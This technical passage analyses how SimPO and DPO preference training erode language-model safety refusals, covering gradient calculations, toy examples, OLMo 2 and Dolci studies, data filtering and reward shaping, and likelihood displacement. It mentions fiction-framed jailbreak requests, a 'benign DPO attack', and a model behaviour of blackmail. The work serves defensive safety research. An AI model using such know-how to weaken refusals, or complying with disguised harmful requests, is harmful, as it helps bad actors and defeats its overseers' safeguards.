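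DPO can fit the preference without making the refusal less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, its loss weight falls to 0.1 once the answer has gained about 22 in total log-probability relative to the refusal. Raising the log-probability of each of the answer's 200 tokens by 0.11 would be enough, with the refusal unchanged. Training will not necessarily leave the refusal unchanged, since the DPO gradient also pushes its log-probability down.

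The factor of ten does not mean that the model stops refusing ten times as fast. Whether a response is a refusal depends largely on its first few tokens, and an aligned model is often nearly certain of these. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose the refusal's first token has probability $p$ and the answer begins with a different token. Raising the answer's first token then lowers the score of the refusal's first token in proportion to $p$, and the direct push against the refusal lowers it in proportion to $1-p$. The total downward push on that score is

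$$0.0088\,p + 0.088\,(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.99$ this sum is about 0.0096, and nine tenths comes from raising the answer. At $p = 0.5$, with the same loss weight, it is about 0.048, nearly all from the direct push against the refusal. In DPO the two coefficients are equal, so the corresponding sum does not depend on $p$. This calculation suggests that SimPO erodes a very confident refusal slowly at first, then faster as the opening becomes less certain. It ignores the effects of other tokens and pairs, so the prediction should be tested by measuring the refusal margin.

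When SimPO makes the rejected response less probable, the lost probability can go to responses other than the chosen one. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, tracked SimPO training on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and found that the chosen responses also became less probable under a range of settings. They attribute this to the gradient on the rejected response, which they say outweighs the gradient on the chosen one as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Because the two responses often share tokens, lowering the probability of one can lower that of the other.

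Their account overstates how large this imbalance can become. They say the ratio of the two gradients becomes infinite, but the gradient of a token's probability shrinks along with the probability, so the gradient on the token's score approaches a fixed limit. The loss weight also falls as the gap grows. Still, a SimPO model can learn to rank an answer above a refusal while making both less probable.

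### When the refusal is the chosen response

Swapping the labels, so that the refusal is chosen and the answer rejected, reverses the direction of the update. Then $u = 2(-0.3) - 2(-0.8) - 1 = 0$, so the loss weight is 0.5. SimPO pushes each refusal token up ten times as hard as it pushes each answer token down. The table gives the coefficients at the start of training, using $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO.

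| | Answer chosen, refusal rejected | Refusal chosen, answer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO loss weight | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| SimPO, each answer token | +0.0088 | −0.0050 |
| SimPO, each refusal token | −0.088 | +0.050 |
| DPO loss weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO, each answer token | +0.050 | −0.050 |
| DPO, each refusal token | −0.050 | +0.050 |

Coefficients from different losses should not be compared directly, because developers choose a separate learning rate for each loss. Ratios within a loss are more informative. In SimPO, the pair that opposes the refusal starts with about 1.8 times the weight of the pair that supports it, because the model already prefers the refusal and has less to learn from the supporting pair. On a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds, SimPO would initially push harder against refusals than for them, whereas DPO would start by weighting the two equally. The imbalance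 should shrink as training makes refusals less likely, since the supporting pairs then gain weight.

*From Threat to Tool* (2025) describes using SimPO to make models safer, with refusals as the chosen responses. Its data pair short refusals, often opening with words such as "I can't" or "Sorry", with longer, detailed harmful responses. It describes length normalisation as particularly helpful for such data. In the invented pair, for example, using totals instead of averages would give the refusal a starting log-probability of −6 and the answer −160, so the loss would be practically zero and the model would learn almost nothing from the pair.

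### How one prompt affects refusals on another

So far the refusal and the answer have belonged to the same training pair. Helpfulness data may contain few harmful prompts, so we also need to know how a SimPO step on one prompt changes refusals on another.

Let $x'$ be a harmful prompt outside the training data, with refusal margin $m(x')$. To first order, a small change $\delta$ in the weights changes this margin by $\langle \nabla_\theta m(x'), \delta \rangle$. For plain gradient descent, $\delta = -\eta g$, which gives the earlier relation $-\eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta m(x'), g\rangle$. Substituting the SimPO gradient for a training pair on prompt $x$ gives

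$$\Delta m(x') \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-u)\left[\frac{\langle \nabla_\theta m(x'), \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\rangle}{|y_w|} - \frac{\langle \nabla_\theta m(x'), \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\rangle}{|y_l|}\right].$$

Each inner product measures how making a training response more probable would affect the refusal on the harmful prompt. It is likely to be positive if the training response is a refusal, since refusals to different prompts use similar words and probably similar internal features. It may well be negative if the response is a compliant answer. With these signs, both terms lower the margin on $x'$ when the pair prefers an answer to a refusal.

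Dividing by length turns each inner product into an average effect per token. A 20-token refusal therefore counts as much as a 200-token answer with the same average effect. DPO doesn't divide by length, so the longer answer would count ten times as much.

When neither response is a refusal, the two terms may largely cancel. In the earlier wine-stain pair, the chosen answer gives instructions and the rejected one suggests a professional cleaner. If deflecting a question shares some internal features with refusing it, training against the deflection will also lower the refusal margin on harmful prompts. If not, the pair may have almost no effect on that margin, or may even raise it.

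Chen and colleagues prove the mirror case, in which supervised training on refusals of harmful prompts raises the refusal margin on harmless prompts that resemble them. They first identify a small set of directions in weight space, the refusal subspace, that accounts for most of the gradients from harmful prompts. They then split the change in the margin into a contribution $A$ from inside this subspace and a contribution $R$ from outside it:

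$$\Delta m = \eta\,(A + R) + O(\eta^2).$$

If $A$ is larger than $|R|$, the margin rises for a small enough learning rate. The proof does not show that this condition holds in a given model, so it has to be measured.

Their measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat support this. Gradients from different harmful prompts were similar to one another. They also aligned better with the gradient for refusing harmless but risky-looking prompts than with the gradient for answering them. An inner product is the same in either order, so if raising refusals on harmful prompts raises them on risky-looking ones, lowering refusals on risky-looking prompts should lower them on harmful ones. A SimPO pair with an over-refusal as the rejected response could therefore weaken correct refusals on other prompts.

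Chen and colleagues also found that gradients from plainly harmless prompts were not very similar to those from harmful prompts. This suggests that a pair about carpets should affect refusals much less than a pair about a borderline request. Both findings come from supervised fine-tuning. A SimPO gradient is a difference between two such gradients, so the similarities may not carry over exactly.

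Small effects can still accumulate. Meng and colleagues trained for one pass over the data in batches of 128 pairs, which would take about 470 steps on 60,000 pairs. If each step lowered a refusal margin by only 0.02, the total fall would be about 9, enough to cancel a refusal's initial advantage of about 8,000 to 1. The real effect will vary between steps because the gradients change as the model does. Meng and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. The first-order relation still holds for the step Adam takes, but the sign of the raw inner product may no longer predict whether the margin falls.

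### Refusals measured before and after SimPO

Meng and colleagues did not test refusals of harmful requests in their original 2024 work on SimPO. They acknowledged that the method "does not explicitly consider safety and honesty" and proposed adding constraints for both. Their preference data, UltraFeedback, mainly concerned helpfulness. They saw some promise for safety in SimPO's high scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score rose from 51.7 to 60.7. But a model can avoid misconceptions and still help with a harmful request, so these scores are weak evidence about refusals.

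"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" reports that SimPO models stayed fairly close to their starting points without a KL penalty. It attributes this to a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models. However, it measures KL divergence on chosen responses to held-out UltraFeedback prompts. A model could stay close to the original on those responses and still change its behaviour on harmful prompts, which are a small and unusual part of what users might ask.

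SimPO training can affect some abilities much more than others. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 67.1 to 65.6, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 68.7 to 50.7. DPO caused a similar drop in maths, to 49.8, even though it uses a reference model. In later runs, Meng and colleagues found that a higher learning rate improved chat performance but caused more forgetting on both tests. Refusals may be more or less fragile than maths, so these results show only that a model can lose an ability while improving on the benchmarks its developers track.

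Few studies report how many harmful prompts a model refuses before and after plain SimPO, and none seem to do so for the checkpoints that Meng and colleagues released. Xiao and colleagues included SimPO in what they describe as a safety alignment comparison. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, and used GPT-4 to compare its responses with the chosen responses in the test data. Their own method won about 60% of these comparisons, and SimPO won fewer. This win rate mixes helpfulness with harmlessness and does not measure how often a model refuses.

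The closest direct comparison concerns a different kind of refusal, declining to answer for lack of evidence. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models 900 questions that the images could not settle, for example because a question rested on a false premise or used a vague description. The correct response was to decline. Without an added instruction, none of the original models' refusals cited safety.

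The training was meant to make the models refuse such questions more often. Suresh and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, SimPO and ORPO. ORPO's loss combines imitation of the chosen response with a preference term and uses no reference model. A model judge labelled the responses. The table gives the refusal rates when the models received only the image and the question.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
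|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

SimPO changed the refusal rate least in all three models, by 6.1, 1.1 and 4.2 points. The 1.1-point change is about 10 of the 900 questions. The pattern was similar when the prompt included an instruction to refuse if the image gave too little evidence, and SimPO then added 2.8 to 7.3 points to the refusal rate.

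One possible reason is that SFT and ORPO directly train the model to imitate the chosen refusals, while SimPO can reduce its loss by making the rejected answers less probable. That alone would not explain why DPO, which also trains only on the gap between chosen and rejected answers, raised the rate by 54 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but by only 4.5 in InternVL3-8B. The learning rate, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ also affect how much each method changes a model, so the ordering could change with other settings.

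The higher rates also included some confused responses that combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. These made up as many as 33.2% of ORPO's responses and 30.8% of SFT's, compared with at most 7.9% of SimPO's. None of the trained models refused a simple request to describe an image, so the training did not make them refuse everything.

SimPO's small effect here is weak evidence that it would preserve safety refusals, because the training data favoured refusing, whereas helpfulness data may favour answering. Different kinds of refusal can also have distinct directions in a model's activations, so a method that barely changes how a model refuses when evidence is missing could still change how it refuses harmful requests.

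## Preference data that reward answering over refusing

Preference training can weaken refusals because some of the training pairs reward harmful answers. In these pairs, the chosen response complies with a harmful prompt and the rejected response refuses. DPO and SimPO both make the refusal less likely relative to the answer, and SimPO pushes down the probability of each token especially hard when the refusal is short. The main danger is that the model can also start to comply with harmful requests that it never saw in training.

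Developers can create such pairs without intending to, as Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a study of the open model family OLMo 2. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.) The developers of OLMo 2 collected responses from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. A grader that gives credit for following instructions will tend to score an answer above a refusal, even when the request is harmful. The method behind Olmo 3 pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's, so it can also reward compliance when the weak model refuses a harmful request and the strong one complies.

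### New compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO on about 378,000 preference pairs. Before DPO, the model refused many harmful requests that came with an instruction about length or format, but afterwards it complied with them. It refused the same requests without the extra instruction both before and after DPO, so a test using only plain requests would have missed the change.

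They measured the effect on 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model answered each prompt 100 times, and GPT-5-mini judged the responses. On one request for false claims about a business competitor, the share of harmful responses rose from 0% to 95%. The effect was larger in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared activations. They first collected 150 prompts on which only the model after DPO complied. For each prompt, they passed the new harmful response and the old refusal through the model from before DPO, averaged its activations over the tokens of each response, and subtracted:

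$$\mathbf{b} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\big[\bar{\mathbf{h}}(y_j^{\text{after}}) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(y_j^{\text{before}})\big], \qquad \mathbf{d}_i = \bar{\mathbf{h}}(y_{w,i}) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(y_{l,i}).$$

The vector $\mathbf{b}$ represents how the model's behaviour changed, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ represents how the chosen response differs from the rejected one in training pair $i$. All the pairs were then ranked by the cosine similarity between the two vectors. A pair ranks high if its chosen response differs from its rejected response in the same way that the new harmful answers differ from the old refusals.

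The prompts in the five highest-ranked pairs requested sexual, crude or mocking material about real or fictional people. In each pair, the chosen response complied and the rejected one declined. The five lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite labels. In one of them, the chosen response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The dataset therefore rewarded both harmful answers and needless refusals.

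A high rank does not prove that a pair caused the change, so Xiao and Aranguri edited the data and repeated the DPO training from the same starting point.

| Change to the data | Relative fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

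The 30,000 pairs were about 8% of the data. Removing them did not noticeably affect scores on school maths or instruction following, while swapping their labels slightly lowered the maths score. Both changes slightly increased over-refusal. Swapping probably had the larger effect on harmful responses because it turns each pair into an example of correct refusal instead of deleting it.

Removing source models is a much less selective edit. If all 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs. Xiao and Aranguri tried four ranking methods for choosing which models to drop, and each picked a different set of four, so the result does not show that any particular model caused the problem.

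They also compared their activation-based ranking of individual pairs with two alternatives. One used GPT-5-mini to score how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The other compared the gradients of training pairs with those of harmful examples. Both did better than the activation method when few pairs were removed, but worse when 30,000 were removed. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

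### The same loss on Dolci and Tulu 3

OLMo 2 might have been an unusual case. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues ran DPO on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in a larger Goodfire study, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). They trained three of the models on Dolci, the public set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, and the fourth, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, on the 337,000 pairs of the Tulu 3 preference mixture. All four had already gone through supervised fine-tuning that included refusals.

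The harmful-response rate in the table is an average over several safety benchmarks, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The next column shows the share of harmless requests from the WildJailbreak dataset that the model answered. Accuracy is the mean score on 17 tasks, mainly in maths and reasoning. Each cell shows the value before and after DPO.

| Model | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy |
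|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% → 21.7% | 88.8% → 98.8% | 40.4% → 43.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% → 13.2% | 89.6% → 98.0% | 54.1% → 62.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% → 14.3% | 90.0% → 100.0% | 58.8% → 69.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% → 19.7% | 88.4% → 97.6% | 50.7% → 62.3% |

DPO made every model more capable and more likely to give harmful help. It also made every model answer more harmless requests, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals, as in Heimann and Jacob's maths experiment. The largest model had the largest increase in harmful responses, so its size did not prevent this. But it trained on different data from the others, so the result does not show that larger models are more prone to it.

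These averages mostly cover disguised requests. Five of the six HarmBench variants use jailbreaks, for example, and two other benchmarks consist of jailbreak prompts. The loss on plain requests could be smaller, as it was in OLMo 2.

DPO's reference model did not prevent the loss of refusals in any of these runs, because DPO still rewards the model for moving towards the chosen response. To preserve these refusals, a regulariser would have to stop the model from fully fitting the preference pairs.

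### How Bhalla and colleagues found the pairs

Bhalla and colleagues first searched the preference data for patterns that a model should not learn, without deciding in advance what to look for. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, each tending to respond to a recognisable topic or style. For each pair of responses, a feature scored +1 if it was active only on the chosen response, −1 if only on the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores over groups of related features, such as those for the same topic.

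They also sorted the pairs into 512 clusters by the subject matter of the responses. For a cluster $B$ and a feature group with average score $u_i$ on pair $i$, they computed

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B}(u_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B}(u_i).$$

Subtracting the average outside the cluster corrects for differences found across the whole dataset. For example, longer responses activate more features of every kind, so almost any feature can appear to be rewarded if chosen responses are longer. A strongly negative $\Delta$ for refusal features means that the labels in that cluster favour refusals much less than the labels elsewhere do.

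These calculations need only the data and the model from before DPO. Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and measured how its responses changed. The predicted changes explained about 90% of the variation in the measured changes across feature groups. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. They also predicted value changes from the preference pairs without any training, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

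Some of the clusters contained pairs that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, reports that many of these requests used fiction as an excuse. In one, the prompt set up a fictional world without ethics and asked for help finding a drug dealer. The chosen response played along, and the rejected one refused. After DPO, a model that had refused a request about an illegal weapon modification tried to help when the request was framed as research for a thriller.

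Ai2 (2026), the institute that created Dolci and Olmo, also describes this regression and says that Goodfire traced part of it to such pairs. The pairs may not account for all of it.

### Training on corrected data

To correct the data, Bhalla and colleagues scored every response with the refusal direction of the model from before DPO. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let $\mathbf{h}_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of a response. The refusal score is the largest projection anywhere in the response:

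$$s(x, y) = \max_{t \in y}\, \langle \mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{v} \rangle.$$

They ranked pairs by $s(x, y_l) - s(x, y_w)$, which is large when the rejected response looks like a refusal and the chosen one does not. They then removed the top 5% (about 13,000 pairs in Dolci) and ran DPO on the rest.

The score is rough because the direction comes from activations at the end of prompts and may represent harm as well as refusal. The maximum over tokens also tends to be higher for longer responses, so a random 5% would be a useful comparison.

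Their second correction, reward shaping, keeps every pair but changes how much the model has to learn from it. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ as the standardised refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] - \kappa\,(s_w - s_l)\Big),$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is again the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the correction. This gives each pair its own target margin. Suppose $\kappa = 2$ and the two scores differ by 2. If the rejected response is the refusal, the pair's initial loss weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing from it. If the chosen response is the refusal, the weight rises to about 0.98. Reward shaping therefore suppresses the harmful lesson and strengthens the opposite one.

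The table shows the results of both corrections after DPO.

| Model and correction | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, filtering | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, filtering | 5.8% | 93.2% | 63.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B, reward shaping | 1.4% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, filtering | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% |
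| Olmo 3.1 32B, reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9% |
| Tulu 3 70B, filtering | 5.0% | 94.0% | 62.2% |
| Tulu 3 70B, reward shaping | 0.3% | 85.6% | 63.1% |

Filtering removed the increase in harmful responses in all four models, and in three the rate fell well below its level before DPO. Accuracy stayed within about one point of that under ordinary DPO, so the pairs that damaged refusals contributed little to the gains on these tasks.

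Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping, which gave the lowest rate of harmful responses in every model but made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests than before DPO. Filtering looks like the better compromise. Every filtered model answered more harmless requests, gave fewer harmful responses and was more accurate than the same model before DPO, although Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful responses fell by only 0.1 points.

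The figures for the two smaller models may somewhat overstate how well the corrections work, because Bhalla and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best. For the two larger models, they report only one setting of each correction, with similar results. On the smaller models, removing 5% of the pairs worked best, but that was the largest share they tried, so removing more might have helped further.

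They also tried steering, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the model's activations during training. When they steered on the chosen responses, the 70B model's harmful-response rate fell only from 19.7% to 17.9%, and the refusal direction afterwards had less effect on whether the model refused. Steering on the rejected responses lowered the rate to 8.8%. Ordinary DPO left the direction's effect on refusals largely intact, even though the models gave harmful responses more often.

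### When the prompts are harmless

The damaging pairs described so far mostly had harmful prompts. Developers also include harmless prompts with a refusal as the rejected response, to reduce over-refusal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that these pairs can have the same effect as pairs with harmful prompts. In their account, the effect depends on whether the model leaned towards refusing a prompt that the training target answers. Training replaces a refusal with an answer both on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that the model mistakes for harmful, and the model may learn to refuse less in general.

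Their evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. One experiment used 100 harmless instructions with harmless answers. They wrote four versions of each instruction, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused at different rates, and kept the answers the same. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the four sets and tested each copy on the 520 AdvBench prompts. A model judge scored the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

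| Training prompts refused before fine-tuning | Mean harm score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

With the original instructions, the score was 1.00, about the same as before fine-tuning. The harm increased with the model's initial tendency to refuse, although every answer in the data was harmless. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small difference between the middle two rows means little.

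A high initial refusal rate was not enough by itself for fine-tuning to erode refusals. Wang and colleagues also made the model refuse harmless instructions by adding alarming words to them. In one dataset, where these words always appeared in the same place, the model initially refused 94% of the instructions. After fine-tuning, only 5% of its responses to AdvBench prompts lacked a refusal phrase. In another dataset, where the same words appeared in varying places, the initial refusal rate was similar, at 91%, but 69% of the AdvBench responses lacked a refusal phrase after fine-tuning.

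Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model can learn a shortcut. If the alarming words always appear in the same place, the model can learn to ignore them there and otherwise refuse as before. If no such rule fits the data, the model has to become less likely to refuse in general. This account is plausible but hard to apply to a new dataset, because they cannot measure in advance whether a shortcut is available.

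Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) that harmless preference pairs favouring answers over refusals can suppress refusals broadly, including on harmful prompts. This fits the gradient measurements by Chen and colleagues, which implied that training against over-refusals could weaken correct refusals.

The account by Wang and colleagues suggests examining the model being trained as well as each preference pair. In the OLMo 2 data, the rejected refusals came from a pool of other models. The model being trained might have answered some of those prompts anyway, in which case the pair would not reverse a refusal. Developers could check this by adding up the probabilities the model assigns to common refusal openings on each prompt. The most worrying pairs would be those where this total is high and the chosen response is an answer,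 and SimPO would give them especially high weight.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

A filter that looks only for harmful content will miss harmless pairs of this kind. Wang and colleagues ran the classifier Llama Guard on the main dataset they built to weaken refusals, and it flagged none of the examples. The filter that Bhalla and colleagues used can catch such pairs because it looks for rejected refusals whether or not the prompt is harmful. Missing these pairs may also be why ranking by toxicity did less well than ranking by activations in OLMo 2.

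Filtering this broadly also removes some pairs that teach the model not to refuse harmless requests. The filtered models answered 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points fewer harmless requests than the models trained on all the pairs. Removing only pairs with harmful prompts would preserve more of the model's willingness to answer harmless requests, but would leave in the pairs with harmless prompts that can weaken correct refusals.

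Filtering did little to change other behaviours in the same study. DPO on Dolci increased the number of broken web links in Llama 3.1 8B's responses to 100 prompts on sensitive topics from 37 to 412. Bhalla and colleagues removed all 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen response, but the model trained on the remaining pairs still produced 354. They also tried filtering out a genre of fan fiction in which fish die from the smell of characters passing gas. In these pairs, the chosen response wrote the scene and the rejected one politely declined. Removing them had almost no effect on how strongly the model's stories showed the features of the genre. The model had already seen many more such stories during supervised fine-tuning, and other preference pairs may have encouraged it to write them.

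In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee report that filtering fails more broadly. They fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 supervised examples and studied several behaviours that appeared, such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible and trained again. This usually worked no better than removing examples at random. Even training on programming problems alone brought out many of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the examples shift the model into a general assistant role that already includes these habits, rather than teaching each habit separately.

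Refusal was the main exception. Removing the examples most associated with it reduced refusals, and adding such examples to the programming data restored them. This is encouraging because it shows that refusals can depend on an identifiable part of the data. But Rosser and Lee removed examples that taught the model to refuse, so their result does not show that a filter will find every pair that weakens refusals. In OLMo 2, more than a third of the harmful responses remained after Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs.

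Replacing a response can work where deletion fails. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a forum post on similar experiments, reports that replacing the responses to small sets of prompts with a different model's responses removed two unwanted behaviours, one of them blackmail, while dropping the same prompts did not. Similarly, swapping labels worked better than deleting pairs in OLMo 2. Replacing responses and swapping labels both give the model an example of what to do instead, as does adding new refusals to the data.

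Filtering is therefore a sensible first step when many of the pairs have a refusal as the rejected response, and it needs no change to the loss. It helps much less when such pairs are rare or the labels already favour refusing, and models can become less likely to refuse in those cases too.

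## Refusals lost when the data prefer refusing

A model can refuse less often after training on preference pairs meant to make it refuse more. DPO and SimPO reward the model only for making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, so both can become less probable. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair. If both responses in the pair are refusals, it may go to harmful answers.

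Researchers call the fall in the probability of chosen responses likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it extends to prompts held out of training.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a harmful prompt: a polite refusal, a blunt refusal and a polite answer. Its internal state consists of two numbers, one for refusing, which starts at 1, and one for politeness, which starts at 2. The model scores each response by multiplying the two numbers by that response's weights and adding the results. It then converts the scores to probabilities.

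| Response | Weight on refusing | Weight on politeness | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (chosen) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Polite answer | −2 | 1 | 0 |

To widen the gap between the two refusals, training moves the state along the difference between their weights, which is −1 for refusing and +1 for politeness. If each step moves the state by half this difference and leaves the weights unchanged, the chosen refusal's score falls by 0.5 per step, the rejected refusal's falls by 1.5, and the answer's rises by 1.5. The last row of the table uses $\beta = 0.1$.

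| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (chosen) | 72.1% | 78.7% | 48.8% | 11.9% |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 26.5% | 10.7% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Polite answer | 1.3% | 10.7% | 48.8% | 87.9% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The loss falls at every step, but after three steps the total probability of refusing has dropped from 98.7% to 12.1%. The chosen refusal at first gains some of the probability that the blunt refusal loses, but then the compliant answer overtakes it. The blunt refusal was also the firmer of the two, so training against it made the model less likely to refuse at all. DPO would keep updating the model after these three steps, because its loss weight has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.43.

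### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration of this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They first used DPO to train models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model would agree with a statement, with single-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at one point in training, on average across runs. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained probability.

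The reversal in OLMo-1B did not last. After 5 training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, but by step 25 the largest gains had gone to other spellings of "no", such as one with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. By this definition, the displacement in OLMo-1B was catastrophic early on and mostly benign later.

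They then tested refusals in two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts were 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, with 85% used for training and the rest for testing. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one. Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

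One pass of DPO over these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on the test prompts were similar. No pair rewarded a harmful answer over a refusal, so the filters described earlier, which target such pairs, would have removed nothing.

The size of the drop depends on the training settings. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which training was stable, $5 \times 10^{-6}$. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Gemma experiment with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a smaller batch size. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts by 3.5 points, compared with 25.7 in the original. The learning rate is more likely than the batch size to explain the difference.

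### The pairs responsible

Razin and colleagues traced the displacement to pairs whose two responses look similar to the model. Their theory for single-token responses works much like the three-response example. If $\mathbf{W}_z$ is the vector of output weights for token $z$, then tokens outside the pair gain most in log-probability when

$$\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\; \mathbf{W}_{\text{chosen}} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

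is large. When the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, the subtraction removes much of what they have in common, such as the meaning "no". What remains may point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

For longer responses, the theory also involves hidden embeddings, the vectors from which the model predicts each next token. This led Razin and colleagues to the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Its length-normalised version is

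$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \langle \bar{\mathbf{h}}_w, \bar{\mathbf{h}}_l \rangle - \|\bar{\mathbf{h}}_w\|^2,$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_w$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_l$ are the average hidden embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means that the two are similar. The original version uses sums instead of averages, which tends to give high scores to pairs with a long rejected response.

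To test the original score, they trained models with DPO on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each centred on a different percentile of the score. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the two responses in a pair and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

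In the refusal data, pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Training on either kind alone reduced refusals about as much as training on all the data. When Razin and colleagues ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, the refusal rate rose. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

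The training set had only about 370 prompts, so this filter, which keeps 5%, leaves fewer than 20 pairs, less than a single batch. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but refusals fell again when more was kept. Some of the benefit may come from making fewer updates, and training on a random 5% would show how much.

Razin and colleagues also trained on SORRY-Bench pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, both labelled by people. The chosen refusals became more probable and the refusal rate did not drop. This fits the theory, but these runs used a fifth of the learning rate of the runs that lost refusals.

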